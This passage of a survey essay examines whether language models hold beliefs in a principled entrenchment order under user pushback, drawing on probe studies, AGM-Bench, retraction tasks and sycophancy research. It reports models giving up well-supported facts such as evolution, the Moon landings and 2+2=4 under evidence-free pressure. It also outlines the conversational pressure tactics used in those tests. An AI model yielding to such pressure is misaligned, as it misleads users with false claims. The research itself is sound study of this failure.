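| Oslo is in Denmark | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Graded stability | 5/5 = 1.0 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

A consistent agent that believed Oslo was in Norway would reject the claims about Sweden and Denmark, so neither would be in X. A low score can therefore indicate that the model's judgments conflict, as well as that a belief is weak.

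### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

To find out what a model believes, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to label statements true, false or neither from the model's internal activations. The training statements included some about invented things, for which "neither" is the right label. The model counts as believing a statement if the probe's most probable label is "true", rejecting it if that label is "false", and having no opinion if it is "neither". The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs. With three labels, it can be as low as one third.

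To estimate Pr(P | x), the researchers gave the model a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and used a second probe to estimate the probability that this sentence was true.

The second probe was trained on labels that ignored whether x had any bearing on P. If x was false, the label was "neither", and otherwise it was the label of P. "Given that Palembang is in the Dominican Republic, Surat is in India" was therefore labeled neither true nor false, although Palembang's location has no bearing on Surat's. A probe could learn these labels by detecting whether x is false and whether P is true, without detecting any connection between the two. Its scores may therefore partly reflect how clearly the model represents each statement, rather than how its beliefs support or undermine one another.

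The researchers tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The statements covered the locations of cities, the medical uses of drugs and the meanings of words.

| Subject | Median stability | Variation in stability predicted by belief probability |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.88 | 46% |
| Medical uses | 0.71 | 39% |
| Word meanings | 0.74 | 47% |

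The last column gives the median across models when a flexible curve predicts each belief's stability from its probability alone. More than half of the variation in stability is unexplained. Some of that may be measurement noise, but the same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or fragile for their probability in different models. After the researchers removed what probability predicted, 99 percent of the correlations between pairs of models were positive, with medians of 0.23 to 0.31 in the three subjects. Dies and colleagues point out that this agreement could also come from using the same statements and the same kind of probe for every model.

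Beliefs about cities had the highest median stability in 11 of the 12 models. The researchers suggest that locations are clearer-cut than medical facts or definitions. The size of the scores depends on how the conditional probabilities are estimated. A second method pushed most scores towards 1 but ranked the beliefs in a broadly similar order.

The probabilities were rarely fully coherent, with at most 0.21 percent of statement pairs meeting all the coherence conditions of the three-valued probability theory that the researchers used. The typical violation was small, and adjusting each probability by about 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicine and 6.2 for words would have corrected it. But even a small adjustment can change a stability score if it moves many probabilities across the threshold.

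### Does stability predict resistance to pushback?

Dies and colleagues also tested whether the model abandoned less stable beliefs more easily under pushback. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability scores. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then sent three bare challenges in a row, such as "Are you sure about that? Could you check your answer again?" They used the same order of challenges for both beliefs in a pair.

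They measured the average change in the probability that the model gave to its first answer after each challenge. This probability changed more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicine and 0.022 for words on a 0-to-1 scale. Only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals lay wholly above zero, and one lay wholly below it.

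If the true difference were zero and the combinations were independent, 30 or more of the 36 would differ in the expected direction less than once in 10,000 tries. The combinations aren't independent, because all the models judged the same statements and many models come from the same families. The result is still decent evidence of a weak tendency across models, but the score would poorly predict any one model's behaviour.

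The probability of a model's first answer can also move more on average when the answer holds than when it weakens. If the probability goes from 0.90 to 0.95, back to 0.90 and up to 0.95 again, the average movement is 0.05. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84, the average is only 0.02. The test therefore doesn't show that models flip less stable answers more often.

Confidence may also explain part of the result. The researchers matched beliefs on the probe's probability, not on the probability of the model's "true" or "false" reply, so the less stable belief in a pair may have started with a less confident reply.

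### Why stability is not entrenchment

Graded stability satisfies dominance if the probabilities are coherent. If P implies Q, then Q is at least as probable as P whatever else the agent supposes, so Q stays above the threshold at least as often.

Stability can violate conjunctiveness for the same reason that probability does. For example, if two beliefs are independent and assuming x lowers the probability of each to 0.6, both stay above a threshold of 0.5, but their conjunction falls below it, to 0.36. The conjunction can therefore be less stable than either belief, whereas in an entrenchment ordering it would be as firm as the weaker one.

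A stability score also depends on which other propositions the researchers include. If they added 95 unrelated statements to the invented case, and none affected the belief about Oslo, its score would rise from 3/5 to 98/100 even though the belief itself had not changed. The researchers therefore attribute the differences between subjects partly to the statements in each test set.

Stability also differs from centrality in Gärdenfors's sense, since a belief might survive every supposition in the set even if no other belief depends on it.

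### Testing the rules of belief change

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests whether models follow the AGM postulates, the rules that any rational belief revision should obey. In its 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios, seven models had to update their conclusions after receiving new and sometimes contradictory information.

All seven models usually accepted the new statement (the *success* postulate) and avoided contradicting themselves (the *consistency* postulate). A high success score is not always desirable under pushback, since the user may be wrong.

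The models systematically violated two of the benchmark's other requirements, *inclusion* and *preservation*. The benchmark describes inclusion as minimal change, but the standard AGM requirement is narrower. A revision may add only what follows from the old beliefs together with the new statement. For example, an agent that learns that Ms Smith is a member of parliament may not also conclude that she is a Liberal, unless its other beliefs imply this.

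*AGM-Bench* uses "preservation" to mean that unrelated beliefs stay as they were. In standard usage, as in *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015), "preservation" is another name for *vacuity*, the rule that when a new statement doesn't contradict an agent's beliefs, the agent adds it and keeps everything else.

AGM theory allows an agent to lose unrelated beliefs when it learns something that contradicts what it believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent that responds to any such contradiction by replacing all its beliefs with the new statement and its consequences. If it learned that Canberra wasn't the capital of Australia, it would also lose its beliefs about oxygen and rice. This agent satisfies every AGM postulate for revision, and all its factual beliefs are equally entrenched. To rule this behaviour out, logicians have to add a requirement of relevance, as Rohit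 Parikh proposed in 1999.

A model that loses unrelated beliefs could therefore still have an entrenchment ordering, though a strange one. Under the standard rule, a model that lost the oxygen belief along with the Canberra belief would be treating them as beliefs to keep or give up together, like the two capitals learned from the same atlas. That would be reasonable only if the beliefs shared a source.

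*AGM-Bench* also tests repeated revision, using postulates that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997. Under one of them, an agent that hears a second statement contradicting the first should believe what it would have believed after hearing only the second. Suppose a model believes that China grew the most rice and accepts a user's claim that India did. If the user then says it was China after all, the model should return to exactly the beliefs it started with, including any others it gave up when it accepted the claim about India.

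The models often failed when they had to make several revisions in a row. They kept using information that a later statement had retracted, and they dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Models trained to reason step by step, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Both models date from early 2025, so current ones may do better. The scenarios are synthetic, so the results probably reflect how models handle premises in a prompt more than how firmly they hold facts from training.

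### Conclusions that outlive their support

A user may dispute a reason for an answer without disputing the answer itself. If another reason still supports the answer, the model should keep the answer. *Belief Revision* (2024) tested about 30 models and found signs that some struggle with this. Models that were good at updating their conclusions often did worse when the new information gave them no reason to update.

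Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, studied this with a selection task. The model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Suppose candidate A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B, then the user withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right choice because B has the highest score. Half of the cases work this way. In the other half, the highest score belongs to a different candidate from the one who had priority, so the answer should change.

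The ten open models always answered correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7 percent when it should stay the same. The researchers ran the same comparison on three existing reasoning benchmarks. bAbI tests whether a model can keep track of events in a short story, while FOLIO and ProofWriter test logical inference. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

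| Test | Before withdrawal | Should keep answer | Should change answer | Should keep, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection task | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

In every test except bAbI, models that answered directly did worse on cases where they should have kept the answer. Brief written reasoning helped with these cases in all four tests but left a gap of 17 points or more in three of them. The selection task gives the clearest evidence, because the models had made no mistakes before the withdrawal. On FOLIO and ProofWriter, many of the later errors may simply continue earlier ones.

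Results on the selection task vary widely between models, which the average doesn't show. Qwen3-14B kept the right answer in only 17.1 percent of the cases where it should have, and changed its answer correctly in all the others. Llama 3.1 8B kept the right answer in 91.1 percent of the cases where it should have, and changed its answer correctly in 96.8 percent of the others. So the failure to keep a right answer isn't common to all language models, or even to all small ones.

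No entrenchment ordering would justify this failure. If neither B nor any other candidate has priority, the rule and the scores together imply that B should be chosen, so an AGM agent would have to keep that answer. It could drop B only by giving up the rule or one of the scores, and the user disputed neither.

A more charitable explanation is that a model might treat the withdrawal as a hint that B is the wrong choice, since people seldom withdraw a statement and repeat their question unless they think it makes a difference. Consistent with this, in some of the written reasoning, models excluded a candidate altogether after it lost priority and compared only the other two. They seem to have treated "B no longer has priority" as "B is no longer eligible".

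Clearer instructions, which might have corrected such a misreading, made little difference. In five of the models, telling the model to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tests on cases where it should keep the answer. A general reminder to be accurate raised it by 1.4 points.

Further training worked much better. Training on examples from the same test raised the five models' scores on these cases by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the test. Training on the selection task alone raised scores on the other three tests by only 2.0 to 6.0 points. Park and colleagues leave open whether the models learned to reassess evidence or just the patterns of each task.

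This matters for user pushback because many objections attack a source or a step in the reasoning. A user might correctly point out that a model cited the wrong year of United Nations data for rice production. If other figures still support China as the answer, the model should correct the citation and keep its answer. If a model dropped an answer whenever one of the reasons for it failed, well-supported facts would look weakly entrenched.

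### Is any fact beyond revision?

Sokol and colleagues looked for beliefs that a model would keep under any pressure. They chose five propositions that they expected to be central to many others: the Earth is round, the Apollo Moon landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. The claim about Madrid was the most peripheral of the five, while arithmetic underlies all reasoning about quantities.

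The researchers tested eight models available by October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. In long conversations, they appealed to the model's trust in the user, raised general doubts about whether it could know anything, exploited its earlier concessions and criticised how it argued. They gave no evidence against the propositions. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment.

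In the current version of the study, from October 2026, every model gave in on at least one path. The older models typically did so after personal appeals alone. Some newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals but gave in when the researchers argued about knowledge or about the model's own style of argument.

Sokol and colleagues report different results in an earlier supplement. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted pushback on all five propositions. GPT-5.2 didn't give way in any of 65 turns, while the smaller GPT-5-mini gave way on every proposition. Some models gave way and then recovered. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, endorsed the claim that evolution is false, then took this back when the user kept pressing.

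The two accounts are compatible if the later conversations were harder to withstand. Sixty-five turns over five propositions is 13 turns each, while the current version describes conversations of 20 turns. The newer models may have kept their positions through the first set of challenges and abandoned them during the longer one. If so, "resisted" in the supplement means only that a model kept its position until that conversation ended.

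The current version uses a very sensitive test of failure. The researchers ran each conversation five times and marked a turn as a failure if the model gave way in any run. With 20 turns, the model has 100 chances to fail on each proposition. A model with an independent 1 percent chance of giving way each time would fail at least once on 63 percent of propositions. Real turns aren't independent, because earlier concessions stay in the conversation, but the criterion still can't separate a model that nearly always holds from one that nearly always yields. The researchers say their results establish that failures occur, but not how often.

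The study also didn't put people through the same conversations. The expectation that people would protect such beliefs comes from earlier work in philosophy and psychology. A person might go along with an insistent speaker without changing their mind, and the study can't rule out that some models did the same. It excluded replies explicitly presented as hypothetical, but a model could go along with the user without marking its reply that way.

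These conversations come closer than most pushback experiments to forcing the choice that an entrenchment ordering is supposed to settle. The researchers tried to get each model to accept a new claim that seemed to conflict with the fact, so that it would have to give up one of the two. On Rott's account, a model that drops the fact and keeps the new claim shows that it holds the new claim more firmly. The newer models rejected the new claim more often, as one would expect if the fact were better entrenched.

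This reading works only if the two claims conflict, and many of the pairs didn't. A model can admit that it can't independently verify its training data and still consistently believe that the Earth is round. If it gives up that belief anyway, it has made a reasoning error and perhaps also revealed a preference between the two claims.

Losing a belief in this way doesn't by itself conflict with the formal theory. Under maximality, an agent must be able to give up its beliefs about the Earth, Apollo, Madrid and evolution. The theory doesn't define what should count as a good reason for giving one up. In these conversations, the models' mistake seems to be giving up such beliefs without any evidence against them.

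An agent whose logic includes arithmetic can't give up 2 + 2 = 4. If it revised its beliefs to include 2 + 2 = 5, it would be committed to a contradiction and therefore to every sentence in its language. But models that endorsed the false sum can still answer other questions normally, which suggests that the concession leaves much of what they would otherwise say unchanged.

Sokol and colleagues were looking for something closer to screened revision, Makinson's model in which no input can change a set of core beliefs. The encyclopedia's argument for the similar idea of shielded contraction is that real agents have some non-logical beliefs that nothing can make them give up. None of the five propositions was in such a protected set for every language model, and the current results suggest that no language model protected all five.

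A test in the supplement makes a fixed core look even less likely. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality in its system prompt, it eventually withdrew its belief in the Moon landings, which it had defended throughout the earlier test. The instruction contained no information about Apollo. If GPT-5.2 has a protected core, the beliefs in it must depend on the role the model is playing.

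A movable cut-off would explain this more simply. The friendly personality might lower the model's resistance to every objection without changing the order in which it gives up beliefs, so it would still give up its belief about Madrid before its beliefs about arithmetic. Sokol and colleagues tested the personality on only one proposition, so their result can't show whether the order changed.

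## Does the observed ordering count as a principled entrenchment?

An ordering of beliefs can fall short of a principled entrenchment by breaking one of Gärdenfors's five formal conditions, or by meeting them all without a good reason for the ordering. An agent that held facts about countries more firmly the earlier the country came in the alphabet could meet all five conditions, but it would have no good reason to defend facts about Albania more firmly than facts about Zambia.

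Most of the formal conditions on entrenchment haven't been tested in language models. Researchers know more about the possible grounds for the ordering. Frequency, confidence and ease of checking can each justify keeping an answer, but only in circumstances that often don't hold.

### The five conditions

| Condition | Tested under pushback? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Not with choices between beliefs | Any list of hold rates meets it automatically |
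| Dominance | No | A test with withdrawn premises hints at violations |
| Conjunctiveness | No | The same test bears on it indirectly |
| Minimality | No | Met by definition if the list contains only beliefs |
| Maximality | Partly | No clear violation |

Hold rates are numbers, so a ranking based on them is always transitive. A test of transitivity would make the model choose which of two answers to keep, repeat this for other pairs, and check whether the choices form a cycle. A model that gave up rice to keep Ouagadougou, Ouagadougou to keep Canberra, and Canberra to keep rice would have no ordering. Challenging one answer at a time can't reveal such a cycle.

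The closest evidence on dominance and conjunctiveness is Park and colleagues' selection task, in which models often dropped candidate B although the rule and the scores still implied that B was the right choice. Dominance requires that conclusion to be at least as entrenched as the conjunction of the rule and the scores, and conjunctiveness requires the conjunction to be as entrenched as its least entrenched part. A model that gives up B but would keep every part under the same pressure therefore has no entrenchment ordering. However, the researchers asked only for the choice, so the models may instead have misread the rule. The premises also came from the prompt, not from training.

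Graded belief stability doesn't fill this gap. Dies and colleagues found the underlying probabilities close to coherent, but they didn't challenge pairs in which one belief implies the other.

Minimality puts everything the agent doesn't believe at the bottom of the ordering, so a ranking that contains only reliable answers can't violate it. The condition depends on what the agent believes, not on what is true, so a model's persistent errors belong in the ordering along with its correct answers.

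Maximality allows only logical truths at the top. In Sokol and colleagues' long conversations, none of the five propositions held in every model. A gentler test can make a model appear to violate maximality, as when nearly all of Gemma-2-9B-it's answers tied at the top. If 2 + 2 = 4 counts as a logical truth, every other belief implies it, so dominance requires it to be at least as entrenched as all of them. A model that gave up the sum but kept its belief about the capital of Spain under the same pressure would violate dominance.

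The *AGM-Bench* results concern the ordering as a whole. Every entrenchment ordering produces revisions that satisfy all the AGM postulates, so a model that violates inclusion, as the standard theory defines it, can't be revising by such an ordering. But the benchmark defines inclusion more broadly, so it is unclear how many of the violations it found meet the standard definition.

### Frequency as a stand-in for testimony

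There is a reasonable argument for holding frequently mentioned facts more firmly. If many people independently check a claim and report it, the claim is probably true, and the number of mentions is a rough count of those reports. Suppose a reader starts out undecided, and each source is three times as likely to state a claim if it is true as if it is false. Five independent sources then raise the odds that the claim is true from even to 243 to 1 (3⁵), a probability of 99.6 percent.

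If four of those sources copied the fifth, the odds are only 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent, but the number of mentions is the same. Training text contains a lot of copying, and a model that learns from counts alone can't distinguish copies from separate reports. The smaller models in the capitals tests seemed to make a similar mistake within a single prompt, where stating a falsehood twice made them more likely to repeat it. Popular misconceptions also break the link between frequency and truth. People may repeat one without copying a particular page, but they share a source of error, so their agreement adds little evidence.

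Gärdenfors wanted agents to keep the beliefs that explain most, not those that appear most often. A film star's birthplace may appear in print more often than a law of thermodynamics, but it explains almost nothing. Researchers could test for his kind of entrenchment by challenging a model on laws and single facts that it states with equal confidence and that appear equally often in its training data, and checking whether it keeps the laws more often.

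It isn't obvious that a chatbot should follow Gärdenfors here. He ranked beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, and a useful belief can be false. Explanatory value seems a good guide to which other beliefs to give up once one has been abandoned. But when a user disputes an answer, the first consideration is how likely that answer is to be true, and frequency is direct, though imperfect, evidence of that.

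### What an objection should do to a confident answer

Probability theory gives a rule for how a model's confidence in an answer should change after an objection. Suppose users object three times as often when the model is wrong as when it is right. An objection then cuts the odds that the answer is right to a third of what they were. An answer held at 0.95 confidence has odds of 19 to 1, which fall to 6.3 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. An answer held at 0.60 has odds of 1.5 to 1, which fall to 0.5 to 1, or 0.33. The model should therefore keep the first answer and stop asserting the second.

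Whether the model should also switch to another answer depends on how its remaining probability is divided among the alternatives. Suppose it gave China 0.60 and India 0.25, with the rest spread thinly over other countries. The user then makes a bare challenge that would be equally likely whichever other country was correct. China falls to about 0.33 and India rises to 0.42, so India becomes the best guess. If the 0.40 not given to China had been spread evenly over eight countries, each would now have 0.08, and China would still be the best guess.

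With a ratio of 3, the model should keep any answer in which its confidence was above 0.75. A more reliable objector raises this cut-off without changing the order of the answers, if the ratio is the same for all of them. But users know more about some things than others. Suppose the disputed answer concerns the user's home town, and the user is 20 times more likely to object if it is wrong than if it is right. The ratio is now 20, and a confidence of 0.95 falls to 0.49 after an objection.

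| Confidence before the objection | After it, with a ratio of 3 | After it, with a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

If the same user also disputes an answer about rice production, where the ratio is 3 and the model's confidence was 0.80, the model should keep the rice answer and give up the one about the town, even though it was more confident about the town. Which answer the model should give up first therefore depends on the user as well as the belief, so a single list of hold rates measured with an anonymous user can't give the right order for everyone.

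All of this assumes that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model reports 0.95 confidence in a group of answers but gets only 70 percent of them right, an objection with a ratio of 3 should reduce its confidence in each of them to 0.44. Keeping those answers would be a mistake, even though it would earn a high deference-consistency score.

Whether the ordering is principled also depends on which measure of confidence the model relies on, and when. In Tran's conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, one more message from the user brought stated confidence closer to accuracy and moved token confidence further from it, but did not change the calibration of P(True). An ordering based on one of these measures may therefore be well grounded before the challenge but not after it.

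Checking an answer can justify holding it more firmly than confidence alone would, because it brings in evidence that doesn't come from the user. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.60, and working it out again gives the same result 95 percent of the time if the answer is right and 20 percent of the time if it is wrong. A matching result multiplies the odds by 4.75. After an objection that divides the odds by 3, the probability is 0.70, compared with 0.33 for an answer the model can't check. The firmer hold is justified only if the model redoes the work. As the truss problems showed, a model can reject a correct solution to a problem it has already solved. Repeating a faulty method adds little evidence, since it may give the same wrong result again.

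In most experiments, a program disputes every answer, right or wrong. Its objections carry no information, so the true likelihood ratio is 1, but the model's input doesn't include that fact. This is a reason to judge the model's response by the evidence it appeared to have, not by whether its new answer was correct. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) adopts this standard.

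### Do models treat the user as evidence?

If models give up answers for good reasons, their response should depend on how much the speaker is likely to know. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the user's opinion has more influence than the same opinion from someone else. The tasks had no certain answer, such as predicting how a negotiation will end or judging whether an action is moral. Each model estimated the probability of an outcome in three versions of the prompt. One gave no opinion, one said that a named person expected the outcome, and one replaced that person with "I".

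The table converts their results, which they report as changes in log-odds, into average factors by which the odds of the outcome changed.

| Model | Adding a named person's opinion | Attributing it to the user instead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.96 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 1.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

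Every model gave the user's opinion extra weight. The two small Llama models shifted toward an opinion almost only when the user held it, while GPT-4o mini shifted mostly because somebody held it, whether or not that was the user. The extra weight could be rational, since a user who describes a situation may know more about it than a stranger. But nothing in the prompts suggested this, and it would hardly justify tripling the odds.

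Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for its prior probability of the outcome, and for how likely the evidence in the scenario was if the outcome did or didn't occur. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the model's own answers implied. The models' typical error was between 20 and 45 percentage points even when the prompt contained no opinion, so their updating was far from Bayesian without any social pressure.

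The user's opinion increased this error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence and usually reduced it when the model had underreacted. This is largely arithmetic, because the researchers looked at cases where the opinion raised the estimate, and raising an estimate that is already too high increases its error. They also left the user's opinion out of the target calculation, so this part of the study gives that opinion no weight as evidence.

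To try to correct the problem, they trained Llama 3.2 1B on those of its own estimates that best fitted Bayes' rule. The model nearly stopped favouring the user, as the extra factor for the user fell from 3.20 to 1.13, but it began deferring to a named person, for whom the factor rose from 0.96 to 1.93.

Shapira and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with settled answers to test two models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and two from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They kept questions that a model answered correctly and added a claim supporting the wrong option that another model found most plausible. They then varied who made the claim.

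The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but they followed experts, reference works and lookup tools much more often than the user. They adopted a source's answer more often as its stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. The same patterns appeared when the claim came after the model had answered. These shifts are in the right direction for an agent that weighs evidence, but the experiment doesn't show that they were the right size.

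A model might also agree in order to please the user. To test this, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. On factual questions, the models therefore seem to respond to the user mainly as a source of information and much less as someone to please.

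The same study found that resisting the user and learning from good sources are hard to separate. In half of the questions, the model's original answer was wrong and the suggested answer was correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and a credible source's 27 percent of the time, compared with 78 and 98 percent for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much better on a test of sycophancy because Sonnet 5 gives way too easily, but Sonnet 5 distinguishes better between speakers. Its odds of adopting an answer were more than ten times as high when the answer came from a credible source rather than the user, while for Opus 5 they were only about 1.4 times as high.

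Instructing models not to defer to the user also made them less willing to accept corrections from credible sources. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights selected using only examples of deference to users. The models then deferred less, and their general abilities hardly changed, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts and tools. When the researchers selected weights using only examples with credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same, compared with 70 to 85 percent when they repeated the original selection with different examples. This suggests that the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

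A low rate of yielding is therefore poor evidence of principled entrenchment. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures, in log-odds, how far a model's expressed support for a claim follows the user's apparent view. In conversation, when a user goes from neutral to 90 percent sure, the odds expressed by Z.ai's GLM-5.2 move by a factor of about 1.85, and those expressed by Claude Fable 5 by about 1.02. When the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted, the factors rise to about 4.7 and 1.5. Botas and colleagues removed prompts that contained new evidence and chose claims about which users are unlikely to know anything a model doesn't, so little movement is probably right here. But they acknowledge that a model too rigid to learn from evidence could score just as well.

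### Do norms of belief apply to language models?

One objection is that a model has no beliefs, so its ordering can be neither rational nor irrational. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) accept a version of this for models that have had only pretraining. They argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. For someone who isn't a chef, believing that they are one is defective, but imagining it isn't. The internal states of a pretrained model serve to predict text, so a false representation that predicts text well isn't defective. They call such a model *arational*, meaning that the norms of rationality don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster.

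Hofweber and colleagues think training for truthfulness can change this. If human raters reward true answers, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states may then count as beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so the model ought to avoid them. Norms of coherence would then apply to most released assistants, though Hofweber and colleagues note that raters can reward only what they take to be true.

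They define how strongly a model believes a claim by asking it whether the claim is true and comparing the probabilities of assent and dissent. If a model gives 0.72 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.08 to "no" and its equivalents, and the rest to evasive replies, its degree of belief is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. They say a stronger belief is harder to give up when new evidence appears or when it conflicts with weaker beliefs, which is very close to entrenchment.

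They then argue that these degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, because otherwise they are needlessly inaccurate. Suppose a model believes a claim to degree 0.7 and its negation to degree 0.5. If inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth, added over both, the total is 0.34 when the claim is true and 0.74 when it is false. With degrees of 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1 as the laws of probability require, the totals are lower in both cases, at 0.32 and 0.72.

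However, this argument supports probability, which violates conjunctiveness. A model could therefore satisfy the norms that Hofweber and colleagues defend without having an entrenchment ordering.

Leitgeb's idea of stable belief offers a way to derive an entrenchment ordering from probabilities. Give the four worlds of the capitals example probabilities of 0.60 (both answers right), 0.25 (only Ouagadougou wrong), 0.10 (only Canberra wrong) and 0.05 (both wrong). With a threshold of one half, a set of worlds is stable if each world in it is more probable than all the worlds outside it together. The most probable world forms a stable set by itself (0.60 against 0.40), and so do the top two worlds (0.25 against 0.15), the top three (0.10 against 0.05) and all four. As *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains, stable sets always nest inside one another when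 there are finitely many worlds. They can therefore serve as Grove's spheres, and here they give the same ordering as before, with Canberra above Ouagadougou.

But stability can be too strict. If the agent is independently 99 percent sure of each of 100 capitals, and every combination of right and wrong answers counts as a separate world, the strongest claim that passes the test is that at least one of the 100 answers is right. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) rejects stability as a norm, partly because it puts implausible limits on what an agent may believe at a given time.

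Hofweber and colleagues also hold that norms for changing beliefs, such as Bayesian updating, don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. This is the most serious challenge to calling an ordering principled, since entrenchment concerns how beliefs change. But they consider changes that developers make from outside, by further training or editing the model. A user's objection at least resembles communication from others, which they count as a source of evidence for people. The experiments by Shapira and colleagues suggest that models respond to such messages partly according to how reliable the speaker seems.

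One can also apply the norms without claiming that models have beliefs. Atwell and colleagues treat the probabilities a model states as behavioural commitments, whatever produces them. If those commitments are inconsistent with each other, people can't safely rely on them for decisions. On this view, developers can use the norms as a standard for what a dependable assistant should do, even if the assistant itself has no obligation to follow them.

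Coherence doesn't track this distinction neatly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tested only pretrained models, which Hofweber and colleagues regard as arational, and found that larger and more capable models update more consistently with Bayes' rule.

### Is AGM theory the right standard?

Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern raise a different objection in *Belief Revision: A Critique*, first published in 1996. They argue that we can't judge whether a postulate is reasonable without describing the situation it is meant for, including what counts as a belief and how far the agent can trust its observations.

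They first criticize success, the postulate that an agent believes the last thing it learns. They imagine a scientist who thinks that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. This one observation probably won't change her mind, and it doesn't have to. Success makes sense if "learning" something means having already accepted it, or if observations are always true, in which case an agent can never observe something and later observe its opposite. Neither assumption holds when a user tells a language model "You are wrong!"

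They also question the seemingly harmless postulate that learning what one already believes changes nothing. Suppose a user who knows West Africa well confirms the model's answer about Ouagadougou. The model's list of beliefs doesn't change, but it now has more reason to keep that one. If the user then says that at least one of the two capitals is wrong, the model should give up Canberra, whereas without the confirmation it should have given up Ouagadougou. An ordering measured at the start of a conversation may therefore be wrong a few turns later.

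Even a revision rule that satisfies the postulates can give poor results. Friedman and Halpern borrow an example from Darwiche and Pearl. Someone sees a strange animal, takes it for a bird, and then notices that it is red. An expert says it is a mammal. Under one well-known rule, which changes the ranking of worlds as little as possible, the observer must also stop believing that the animal is red.

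These criticisms count against using the whole of AGM theory to grade a chatbot, and especially against rewarding it for accepting whatever the user says. They are weaker objections to the idea of an entrenchment ordering. Friedman and Halpern describe a setting in which a new claim is weighed against existing beliefs, and its plausibility depends both on how likely the agent was to hear it if it were true and on how plausible it was beforehand. The Bayesian example above works the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision and describes a similar approach called *semi-revision*, in which an agent accepts a conflicting claim only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. Both approaches still need some measure of how firmly the agent should hold its existing beliefs.

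### One ordering or many?

The most damaging objection comes from the experiments. If changing a few words changes which answers a model gives up, the model may have a different ordering for every wording, and there would be no particular reason to call any one of them its entrenchment.

A rational agent would also vary its responses somewhat with the wording of the pushback. A user who says "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong" offers evidence that a user who asks "Are you sure?" doesn't, so the model should give up more answers. If it gives up the same answers as before plus some others, it has one ordering and a cut-off that moves. Even a change in the ordering can be reasonable if the wording shows that the user knows more about one subject than another.

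This defence doesn't cover changes that carry no evidence. Moving the instruction to reply with a single letter gives a model no evidence about its answer, yet it changed how often small Qwen models gave in to pushback. Nor does a "friendly" personality provide evidence about the Moon landings. If such changes only move the cut-off for giving up an answer, the model has an ordering but applies it inconsistently. If they also change which of two answers the model gives up first, the ordering is partly an artefact of the prompt. Averages over many questions can't distinguish these cases.

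Tran goes further, arguing that two measures of confidence can't both be measuring a single underlying confidence if they respond to different parts of the user's message and give conflicting results for the same conversation. This is a strong reason to doubt that "the model's confidence" is one quantity that could justify its ordering. The model could still give up its answers in a stable order, since hold rates could agree across wordings even while measures of confidence diverge. But a researcher who found such an order would have to show which measure, if any, it followed, and whether that measure was calibrated for those answers.
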